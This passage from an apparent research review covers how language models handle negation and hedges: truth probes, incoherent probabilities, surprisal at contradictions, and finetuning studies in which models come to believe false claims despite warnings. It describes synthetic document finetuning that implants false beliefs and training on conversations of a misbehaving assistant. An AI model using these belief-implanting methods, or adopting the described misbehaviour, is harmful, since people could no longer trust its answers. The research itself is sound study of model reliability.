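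Yanaka and Yamamoto then tested whether the models had learned a reusable procedure from the examples. They extracted internal numbers that summarised the task and inserted them while the model read a new sentence without examples. With these numbers inserted, the models found the negation word in 80% to 90% of the sentences they had previously got right, but found the part of the sentence it negated in only 0% to 50%. Recognising "not" therefore seems to be easier than identifying what it negates, though longer answers may also be harder to trigger this way.

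### Probes for truth

Even when a model gives the wrong answer, its internal activations may distinguish true negated statements from false ones. Researchers check for this by training probes to tell the two apart. If a probe detects truth, it should work as well on "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as on "The city of Paris is in France".

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using only plain statements about cities. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

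From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, however, they scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 because they labeled true statements as false and false statements as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both plain and negated statements.

A probe would produce this reversal if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair, so such a probe would label it true. People's early brain responses to the robin sentences also tracked whether the words belonged together.

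Researchers had already disagreed about what such reversals show. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that some earlier probes failed on negated statements, which cast doubt on using them as lie detectors. Marks and Tegmark reported the same year that probes could work on new topics and sentence structures, and took this as evidence that models represent truth consistently. Bürger and colleagues tried to reconcile the findings by identifying two patterns in the activations. One tracks truth with or without "not" in the statement, while the other reverses when "not" appears.

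Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these patterns depends on the layer. In layer 7, the pattern that reverses explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general pattern explained about 10%. In layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general pattern explained more than the one that reverses. Researchers who examined different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

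The dispute over whether models have a single representation of truth also involves statements without negation. In layer 25, probes trained on plain facts worked on negated facts and on two facts joined by "and", but did much worse on statements about how many cities in a list belong to a country. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the pattern the probes detected. These results fit better with a representation that works for simple facts than with one that covers every kind of truth.

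Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, and a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the activations in layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, whether a phrase followed "not", but the model chose the right answer for only about half of the negated prompts.

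## Do a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up, and does it notice contradictions?

The probabilities that models give to a claim and its negation often don't add up to 1. In a test where GPT-5 could see its recent answers, its totals differed from 1 by almost nothing on average. Qwen3.8-27B's totals differed by an average of 0.293 when researchers read its probabilities from the first word of its reply. Models also tend to give a lower probability to a word that contradicts an earlier sentence. A model can do this without recognising the contradiction, and the tendency can fail even with sentences as simple as "John is not in the kitchen."

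### A bet that loses either way

Suppose one bet pays a dollar if a patient is stable, and another pays a dollar if the patient is not stable. Someone who gives "stable" a probability of 0.70 and "not stable" a probability of 0.50 should be willing to pay 70 cents for the first bet and 50 cents for the second. Buying both costs $1.20, but exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not the patient is stable.

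When the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the person loses money by selling both bets. At 0.40 and 0.30, they would collect 70 cents and then have to pay out a dollar.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that betting according to a set of probabilities can lead to a Dutch book exactly when those probabilities break the rules of probability theory. Probabilities that follow the rules are called coherent, but they can still be badly wrong, as when someone assigns a probability of 1 to a dying patient being stable and 0 to the patient not being stable.

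Another argument, cited by Hofweber and colleagues, doesn't involve betting. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. One way to measure error is to square the distance of each probability from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and add the results. The person with 0.70 and 0.50 then has a total error of 0.34 if the patient is stable and 0.74 if not. Lowering the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40 cuts those errors to 0.32 and 0.72.

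Software that acts on a model's probabilities can make errors when the probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to more than 1. If a program accepts every claim with a probability above 0.5, and a model gives 0.70 to "The patient is stable" and 0.60 to "The patient is not stable", the program will accept whichever one it checks.

### What counts as a model's credence?

A credence is the strength of a belief, expressed as a probability. Hofweber and colleagues propose reading it from how likely a model is to say yes when someone asks whether a claim is true:

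credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Assent covers "yes", "yeah" and similar replies, and dissent covers "no" and its equivalents. If assent has a probability of 0.60, dissent 0.20 and all other replies 0.20, the credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure" so researchers can separately check whether a model's hedges match its credences.

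A model trained only to match text may have no beliefs to measure, and its credences need not be coherent, because the people who wrote the text contradict one another. If the text contains enough inconsistent claims, a model that has learned it well could give both a claim and its negation a credence above 0.5. Hofweber and colleagues therefore demand coherence only of models whose further training rewards truthful answers. They also don't define the credence in a negation as 1 minus the credence in the claim, because then no model could fail a test of whether the two add up to 1.

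Asking a model to state a number avoids the question of what next-word probabilities mean, but the number may not reflect a belief either.

### Early tests and a comparison with people

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for probabilities of future events. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics, and asked about combinations such as "rainy and cold" and "rainy or cold". They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of them was

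P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' sums were often above zero and followed a pattern already seen in people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero, sums with one extra added term were too high, and sums with two extra were higher still. The larger models made smaller errors.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from research on people, the Bayesian Sampler. On this account, a person has a coherent underlying probability θ but can't read it off directly. They draw N samples from it, like remembering N similar days, and combine them with a prior assumption that pulls the answer towards 0.5:

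average answer = N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

A larger β pulls the answers more strongly toward 0.5. With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, 0.3 becomes 0.34 and 0.8 becomes 0.74. The underlying probabilities fit the equation above, since 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0, but the answers give 0.5 + 0.34 − 0.74 = 0.10.

For a claim and its negation, though, the pull toward 0.5 cancels out, because it raises one probability by as much as it lowers the other. An underlying 0.9 becomes 0.82 and its complement of 0.1 becomes 0.18, which still add up to 1. So a model could fail many of Zhu and Griffiths's tests and still, on average, give complementary probabilities to a claim and its negation.

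The evidence for the account is limited. A rival theory, in which people reason coherently but make random errors, also fits the models' answers. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern of sums too, although these models didn't do that.

### Negation pairs: Jev and Qwen

A more direct test came in September 2026, soon after the company TypeSafe AI released Jev. This model answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text, so that software can act on them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open chat model. The three researchers work at Northeastern University in Shenyang, China, list no affiliation with TypeSafe, and used Jev through a commercial service.

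The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the models judged how two sentences relate, and in the other 60, they judged the conclusion of a set of medical passages. For each label, the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?" They avoided "Is the label not X?" because in English it can sound like a request for agreement.

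This gave 480 pairs of answers. The researchers read Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the first token of its reply and from numbers it stated.

| | Average distance from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Above 0.5 for both | Below 0.5 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, stated numbers | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

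Qwen's first-token probabilities for a claim and its negation mostly added up to less than 1. On average, it gave 0.11 to the claim that the label "entailment" applied and 0.42 to the claim that it didn't. The word "not" doesn't seem to be the main cause. The researchers also asked whether the label was "either" of the other two, which means the same as "not X". Since exactly one of the three labels always applies, coherent answers to either kind of question must average two thirds across the three labels. Qwen's average fell short by 0.169 with "not" and by 0.232 with "either".

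Its stated numbers erred in the other direction, adding up to slightly more than 1 on average. About 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. If a model gives one of these to a claim and the other to its negation, the sum is exactly 1, but if it gives 0.95 to both, the sum is off by 0.90. This helps explain why the sums were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but had almost twice the average error. On 57 pairs, the claim and its negation were both above 0.5 or both below it.

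Jev's errors came mostly from the plain claims. It gave single labels an average probability of 0.380 instead of one third, so its answers for the three labels added up to 1.14. Its average for negated claims was within 0.01 of the correct value. Jev was also more coherent when its probability for the plain claim was near 0 or 1. The gap averaged 0.018 in those cases, compared with 0.142 when the probability was near 0.5. Qwen's first-token probabilities showed no such improvement.

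Li and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the difference between the two models. They asked Jev the same questions twice and found that random variation would account for a gap of only about 0.013. On pairs where Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to the plain claim, Jev's gap was 0.028 and Qwen's first-token gap was 0.257.

But they tested only one chat model, with its reasoning turned off, so the results don't show that specialised models are more coherent in general. They also didn't measure how much the answers change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Jev's answers to "not X" and to the equivalent "either" question differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation gap, so some of that gap may reflect sensitivity to wording of any kind.

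### GPT-5 and 553 people

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5, a reasoning model, with people. The human answers came from an earlier study, conducted shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win certain states. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, telling it that person's age, gender, education and home state. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions, with the same instruction to give first impressions.

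The sum of people's probabilities for Trump winning a state and for Biden winning it differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. For any two states, there are four possible combinations of winners. When people gave probabilities for all four, their sums differed from 1 by 1.25 on average, which means that many of the sums must have been above 2. GPT-5's sums differed from 1 by about 0.001.

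The test was easier for GPT-5 than it looks from these figures. The researchers kept its seven most recent questions and answers in view, and the six questions about single states came first. So when GPT-5 gave Biden's chance of winning Ohio, it could see any answer it had already given for Trump and subtract that from 100. People had also answered these questions in one block, so they could have done much the same, but mostly didn't, perhaps because they were following the instruction to be intuitive.

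None of the questions contained "not", either. "Biden wins Ohio" is the negation of "Trump wins Ohio" only if we assume nobody else can win. Imannezhad and colleagues note that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation come much closer to adding up to 100% when the negation is explicit and the task is clear. In the University of Illinois survey, for example, the median answers for "probably" and "probably not" nearly added up to 100%.

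GPT-5's probabilities weren't fully coherent. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, it rated the combination as more probable than one of the events alone, which can't be true. People made this error in 58.5% of their judgments. A model can therefore pass the negation test and still give inconsistent probabilities elsewhere.

### Betting against 15 models

De Finetti's theorem also lets us check many related answers at once. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 questions, covering every combination of four ranges, each in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit, per dollar at stake, that someone betting against the answers could guarantee.

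In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to it falling in either. Someone could buy a bet on each range, sell one on the combined range and keep the difference of 0.0334 whatever happened. Divided by the three bets, the profit is about 0.011 per dollar at stake. For a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit per dollar is half the difference between the sum of their probabilities and 1, so probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50 would give 0.10.

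The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then found that GPT-OSS-120B answered more coherently when asked about an event and its complement together, and that asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence. This makes it more likely that GPT-5 benefited from seeing its earlier answers. Irrelevant remarks made the answers less coherent. The guaranteed profit rose when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and rose most when the user said they felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

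### Does next-word prediction make incoherence unavoidable?

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that "not" should be an operation that turns a probability p into 1 − p, but that a language model treats it as one more token to blend into its representation of a text.

Asher and Bhar's proof relies instead on the fact that a language model spreads its probability over strings of words. "The patient is stable" and "The patient is not stable" are only two of an enormous number of possible strings. If any other string has some probability, the probabilities of these two must add up to less than 1. Coherent probabilities for a claim and its negation must add up to exactly 1, so they conclude that the model must make logical errors.

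The argument assumes that a string's probability is the model's probability that the string is true. But a true sentence can be unlikely as text, because countless other sentences could be written instead. Hofweber and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by comparing only assent and dissent. Asher and Bhar's own experiments are consistent with this objection. After training on question answering, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa made no mistakes on simple yes-or-no questions about negated sentences, which the researchers attribute to the models having only two answers to choose between.

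The proof also can't explain the errors in the negation-pair test. It implies sums below 1, but Jev's probabilities and Qwen's stated numbers added up to more than 1 on average. The proof doesn't depend on how a model represents "not", so it would also apply to a model that handled the word perfectly but still assigned probabilities to strings.

Asher and Bhar extend the argument to models that reason in steps. If each step has a probability slightly below 1, the probability of the whole chain falls as the chain gets longer. At 0.99 per step, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37. They infer that a model will eventually prefer an invalid step. This doesn't follow, because a model generates each step given the ones before it, and the probability of a valid next step can stay at 0.99 however long the chain becomes. A model with a constant chance of error will still slip at some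 point in a long enough chain, but it may then detect and correct the mistake. The proof doesn't establish how often errors happen, and in practice reasoning has greatly improved some models' answers about what is necessary and possible.

The researchers propose taking the model's probabilities for the plain sentence and subtracting each from 1. If the model gives Paris 0.80, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.05 as the capital of France, then "not Paris" gets 0.20, "not Toulouse" 0.85 and "not Marseille" 0.95. On one set of 2,926 fill-in-the-blank prompts, RoBERTa had given the same answer with and without "not" in 1,038 cases, and the repair reduced that to zero. On a set of inference questions with negation, it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 43% to 72%. But the method requires knowing exactly which words "not" applies to, and the researchers marked this by hand in their inference data.

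### Training a model to avoid sure losses

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, makes a narrower argument about next-word prediction. Suppose half the writers in the training text say a treatment works and half say it doesn't. The believers write formally 70% of the time and the sceptics 30%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "it works" a probability of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after a casual one. Someone could buy a bet on the treatment at 0.30, sell it at 0.70 and gain 0.40 whether or not the treatment works.

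The model correctly treats style as evidence of who is writing, but the way a user phrases a question is no evidence about the treatment. According to Dragonevskiy, more text of the same kind wouldn't fix the resulting inconsistency, because nothing in the training compares the model's answers to two phrasings of one question. Within each style, the probabilities of the claim and its negation still add up to 1, so the effect of style explains inconsistency between phrasings rather than failures of negation.

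Dragonevskiy's remedy is to penalise a model during training by the profit a trader could guarantee against its answers. Without the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 allowed a typical profit of 0.282 on a claim and its negation, so the two probabilities typically added up to 0.56 more or less than 1. With the penalty, the profit fell to 0.0015. Accuracy on facts was about the same, at 83.2% without the penalty and 84.8% with it.

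An earlier version rewarded coherence alone, and two of its four training runs produced models that gave consistent but uninformative answers. Probing showed that a model can do this by assigning every claim a probability of 0.5 or by giving very confident answers unrelated to the truth. The successful version also rewarded accurate probabilities for claims whose truth was known. That reward on its own reduced the profit from 0.282 to 0.118, so the betting penalty was not responsible for all of the improvement.

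The results were less reliable for a model with 7 billion parameters. The guaranteed profit on negation fell to zero, but in one of four runs accuracy on facts dropped to 51%. Even before this training, the model was nearly certain of most of its answers, including ones about fictional people and objects. Some of its apparent coherence therefore came from overconfidence, since a model that always answers 0 or 1 can easily give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

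### Surprise at a contradiction

A model can also react to a contradiction while reading, before anyone asks it a question. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, measured this with surprisal, which is higher the less likely a word w is after the preceding text C:

surprisal = −log P(w | C)

They joined pairs of sentences with "Since" and "therefore", then averaged the surprisal of the main words in the second sentence. They tested four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The score in the table is the chance that a contradictory pair has higher surprisal than one that isn't, so guessing would give 50%.

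| Type of sentence | Number of pairs | Scores of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1,000 | 66.7–69.6% |
| Where a person is | 120 | 56.1–86.9% |
| Facts about capitals, languages and software | 300 | 98.1–100% |

The link is real but modest for everyday scenes. The near-perfect scores on facts are less impressive than they look because the contradictory sentences were also false, so a model could give them high surprisal without noticing the contradiction. Even with no earlier sentence to contradict, "Brasília" had a surprisal of 18.1 after "The capital of Malta is", compared with 0.16 for the correct answer, "Valletta".

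Shi and colleagues therefore swapped the sentences, so that a true statement followed a false one and contradicted it. The surprisal of "Valletta" rose to 2.5 after the statement that Malta's capital is Brasília, and to 12.8 when "Since" and "therefore" joined the two sentences, so the earlier sentence clearly had an effect. But surprisal separated contradictory pairs from the others less well after the swap, because the models' knowledge of the facts now lowered the surprisal of the contradicting statement.

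Llama 3.2 3B had trouble with negation even in very simple sentences. After "John is not in the kitchen", the continuation "John is in the kitchen" is a contradiction, yet "kitchen" had the third-lowest surprisal of the words compared. The word had just appeared, and models tend to repeat words from the preceding text.

Text can also be surprising without being contradictory, as in "The patient is stable. The patient keeps bees", which contains an unexpected word. Surprisal depends on sentence order and word choice, but two claims that can't both be true contradict each other whatever their order or wording. A classifier's small drop in confidence when "healthy" appeared with "dying" could also be a response to an unusual combination of words.

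A model can assign low surprisal to a word that creates a contradiction and still recognize the contradiction when asked about it. After "John is in the bedroom", Llama again gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal, but when the researchers showed it both sentences and asked directly, it correctly answered that they contradict each other.

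## What does a model learn from text that calls a claim false or doubtful?

When a prompt contains a false story and a warning that it is false, a language model usually treats the story as false. Training a model on the same text can instead lead it to treat the story as true. In experiments published in May 2026, models trained on stories marked as false asserted them almost as often as models trained on the same stories without the warnings. Putting "not" inside the claim itself largely prevented this. It is much less certain that warnings also fail in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which models acquire most of their knowledge.

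### Reading a document and training on it

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and they stay fixed while it answers a prompt. The model can still make mistakes about negation in a prompt, as when it answers "Madrid" to a question about what is not the capital of Spain. But when a prompt includes a false story with a warning that it is false, the warning is available to the model as it answers, and the story doesn't change the weights.

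Finetuning is further training on a chosen set of texts. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which is the average surprisal of the document's tokens.

Suppose a document opens with a warning that its claims are false, then names the singer Ed Sheeran as the winner of an Olympic race. If the model gives "Sheeran" a probability of 1%, the name has a surprisal of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 50% lowers the surprisal to 0.7. The model can learn to give the name a higher probability only after such a warning, or whenever the race comes up. Either change improves its predictions on this document, but with the second, the model will also name Sheeran when a user asks who won.

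Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already seen signs of this in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which one model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat an invented fact as true, and another model trains on them. They put a disclaimer at the top of every document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. The disclaimer weakened the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily spotted the disclaimer.

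### Ed Sheeran's gold medal

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much more insistent warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated varied documents presenting each claim as true, then began and ended each document with several sentences saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

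The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim. To measure belief, they asked 50 questions of four types about each claim and counted how often the answers treated it as true. Some questions were open-ended, some asked the model to fill in a gap, and others tested whether the model would stand by the claim or was just repeating it.

| What the model received | Average belief |
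|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that negated the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Training without warnings raised belief by 89.9 points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by only 3.8 points. Placing a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim also made little difference. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

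Corrections helped more. Documents that named Noah Lyles as the real winner, for example, gave the model a competing answer to learn. But average belief remained at about 40%, and it was highest for the more plausible claims.

For the last row of the table, the researchers wrote new documents that treated the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and to 7% for the other, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. The model gave the correct answer to open-ended questions about him but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a gap. Repeated training on "Brennan Holloway is not a dentist" had linked the name to the job, much as people who read that a patient is not diabetic still have diabetes in mind. When the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict words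 about dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%.

One likely reason for the difference is that the model is trained to predict the words in a document. If a document says "The following is false" and then tells the story, the model is still trained to produce "Sheeran won", whereas a document that says "Sheeran did not win" trains it to produce the denial.

### What "belief" means here

A model that answers questions as if a claim were true may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents without warnings. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game where choosing a card depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents.

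Slocum and colleagues found that models could apply implanted facts in other tasks. For instance, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F would use that temperature in code for a smart oven. Models also mostly kept their implanted beliefs, except the least plausible ones, when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. Models that had only been told the false fact in a prompt often gave it up in the same kind of debate.

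In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated Qwen3-8B's activations into words and measured how strongly "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared. These words appeared strongly when an ordinary copy of the model was given a false fact in its prompt, but much less in a copy trained on documents asserting that fact. Such training can therefore change how the model internally represents a false fact, but none of these documents carried warnings, so the results don't show how strong the effect would be if every document denied its own claims.

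### Fiction, low probabilities and bad behaviour

Mayne and colleagues also replaced the warnings with four other kinds of label. One described the claims as fictional, and another gave a claim a 3% probability of being true. They tried each label at the start and end of the documents and around every sentence that mentioned the claim. For the smaller Qwen model, average belief in the claims rose from 12.0% before training to above 97% afterward in every case.

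A reader who trusted the 3% label should give the claim about a 3% chance of being true, so the model learned almost nothing from the number. The label was in every document the model trained on, unlike a hedge that a model drops when it rewrites a report, which later readers never see.

The test doesn't show whether training preserves the difference between "probably" and "possibly". Belief was above 97% for all the labels, so a stronger label could hardly produce more belief than a weaker one. The labels also stood outside the claim, where "false" had also failed to prevent belief. A fairer test of hedges would train one model on "Sheeran probably won" and another on "Sheeran possibly won", then compare the probabilities the two models give to the claim.

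Warnings about behaviour worked somewhat better than warnings about facts. The researchers wrote conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly, and put a notice at the top saying that models should not respond like this. Training on these conversations made Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehave about as often as training without the notice did, especially on questions close to the training examples. Not all the other models showed this effect. Vladimir Ivanov, who has compared these results with related work, estimates very roughly that the notices prevented 20% to 80% of the bad behaviour.

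### Why training might favour the false claim

Mayne and colleagues argue that models are biased towards solutions that treat the claim as true. A model could learn to predict the documents while still treating the claim as false, but training tends not to produce this result.

They tested this on the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained the smaller Qwen model on documents with repeated warnings, together with answers to 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the untrained model, so they either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents and still reject the claim when asked. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers, so the typical probability it gave to the next token rose from about 14% to 33%.

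Rejecting the claim therefore didn't make the documents harder to predict. But in the second phase, when the researchers removed the 150 questions and continued training on the documents alone, belief in the claims rose quickly. The rise was largest for the most plausible claims.

This is good evidence that a model can train on the documents without accepting the claim, but that they still make it more likely to do so. The researchers leave open why. Some of the rise could also be due to ordinary forgetting, since models often lose what they learned in one round of training during the next. Using unrelated documents in the second phase would show how much of the rise is due to forgetting.

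In a short experiment left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and a full document in the model's reply, then trained the model only on the reply. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all. Perhaps it could take the false details from the user's message and so didn't need to store them in its weights.

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that it had learned to play a role without changing its normal answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the model's belief in the claims but didn't always prevent it.

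*Inoculation Prompting* uses this idea deliberately by putting an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait before the training examples that show it. In one test, all the example answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model still used capitals but was much less likely to answer in Spanish.

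In *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, Ivanov asks why an instruction should hold back a trait when a warning doesn't hold back a false claim, and notes that inoculation is usually incomplete too. Mayne and colleagues tentatively suggest that text placed before an example limits how far the model generalises from it but doesn't stop the model learning the example itself. That would fit their finding that notices against bad behaviour failed most on questions close to the training data.

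### Does ordinary pretraining do this?

Critics of the paper asked how models could learn that Harry Potter is fictional if such labels have no effect on what they learn. Their training data includes a great deal of text that tells his story as though it happened, yet they don't describe him as real.

Mayne and colleagues reply that many other documents discuss Harry Potter as a character in books and films, so a model has plenty of direct statements to learn from. In an unpublished test, they trained a model on an equal mix of documents that asserted a claim and documents that negated it within the sentence. The model's belief in the least plausible claims ended up near zero. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that labels may do little damage in pretraining if enough other text states the truth plainly.

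Another objection is that finetuning repeats one invented claim thousands of times, whereas pretraining mixes such a claim with text on everything else, including true accounts of the same event. A model that expected "Sheeran" in every discussion of the race would then do worse on the accurate reports, so training would push it to distinguish them from the invented ones. How fast training changes the weights may also matter. Mayne and colleagues agree that slower training and more varied data are worth trying, and Ivanov points out that in their results, fewer training steps weakened the effect of the documents with repeated warnings.

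Some readers suspected that the result came from LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers had varied the number of added weights, up to the limit of the service they used, and the results were stable. They haven't ruled out that training all the weights would give a different result.

Retracted scientific papers might provide a natural test, because publishers often leave the text in place and add a notice at the top. In rough early trials, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it. They didn't pursue this, because the training data may also contain copies from before the retraction and articles about it.

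Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 prominent retracted articles. The models answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. The retraction notices may have been missing from the models' training data, so these errors are not clear evidence that the models ignored them. The models may also answer "not retracted" by default, since they rarely called any article retracted. When given the title and abstract, they made that mistake for only 28 of 34,070 sound articles.

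Pretraining can teach a model behaviour that its texts merely describe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and found that adding more documents about misbehaving AI systems made the models misbehave more. But they compared different amounts of such text, so their results don't show whether a warning on each document would have reduced the misbehaviour.

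### Can models learn to use the labels?

Mayne and colleagues think models may have seen too few documents that label claims as false or doubtful to learn what the labels are for. If so, training on many labelled claims, along with plain statements that those claims are false, might teach them. A small trial of this had mixed or negative results.

Sutradhar and Roger had more success with a label that tells the model to accept a claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, put a tag stating the fact before each document, and rewarded the model only for predicting the document. They then put new facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. A model can therefore learn a general rule for using a label if it sees the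 label with enough different facts, though learning to reject a claim may be harder.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on artificial text in which written reasoning marks claims as confident or uncertain. When the models later wrote about a topic, three of the four were less accurate if their own reasoning contained mostly markers of uncertainty. Their shares of correct statements fell from 35% to 25%, from 50% to 41% and from 44% to 40%. These models had learned to use the markers as a rough signal of their own reliability. That is a different skill from storing a doubtful claim as doubtful, but it shows that models can learn something useful from epistemic markers in training text.

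### Do people ignore such warnings too?

People also come to believe things through repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate a statement as slightly more true if they have seen it before. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for small studies with inflated results.

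In research they review, labelling a statement "false" eliminated the effect, while labelling it "disputed" did little. Other experiments found that people who first saw a false claim in a correction didn't believe it more than people who had never seen it. By contrast, documents that said "false" throughout moved Mayne and colleagues' models from almost complete disbelief to almost complete belief.

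A few readers of the paper defended the models by arguing that a denial can be evidence that the claim is worth denying. If somebody insists at length that the prime minister was not in a shop last Tuesday, a listener may start to suspect that he was. But this reasoning applies equally to "The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win", and the models learned opposite things from the two statements.

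Stories may be harder for people to discount than bare claims. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) paid online participants for accurate answers and found that false numbers had little or no effect on participants' beliefs, whereas false stories had a substantial effect. The documents about Sheeran were mostly narrative, so some people who read thousands of them might come away with a vague sense that he had once been an athlete, but they would be unlikely to name him as the Olympic champion.

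## Why do strong markers register more reliably than graded ones?

The pattern comes from one small test of a classifier, in which UAT-LITE became less confident after "might" but not after "probably" or "possibly". When chat models are asked what probability words mean, they rank them in much the same order as people do. But that ranking doesn't always carry over to their answers. Most are fairly consistent about whether they hedge an answer but much less consistent about which hedge they use.

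For classifiers, the best-supported explanation is that their training labels don't reward the distinction. For chat models, there is evidence that uncertain wording depends on a small set of internal features, and that the models used to score answers in training give hedged answers lower scores. Nobody has tested whether either of these makes chat models register graded hedges less reliably.

### Is the information missing inside the model?

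BERT represents words such as "probably" and "possibly" differently. If it didn't, no later step could tell them apart. Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, combined eight modal adverbs, from "maybe" to "definitely", with 40 common adjectives. They subtracted BERT's vector for the adjective alone from its vector for the adjective with the adverb, then measured how far the difference pointed from the weak end of the scale toward the strong end.

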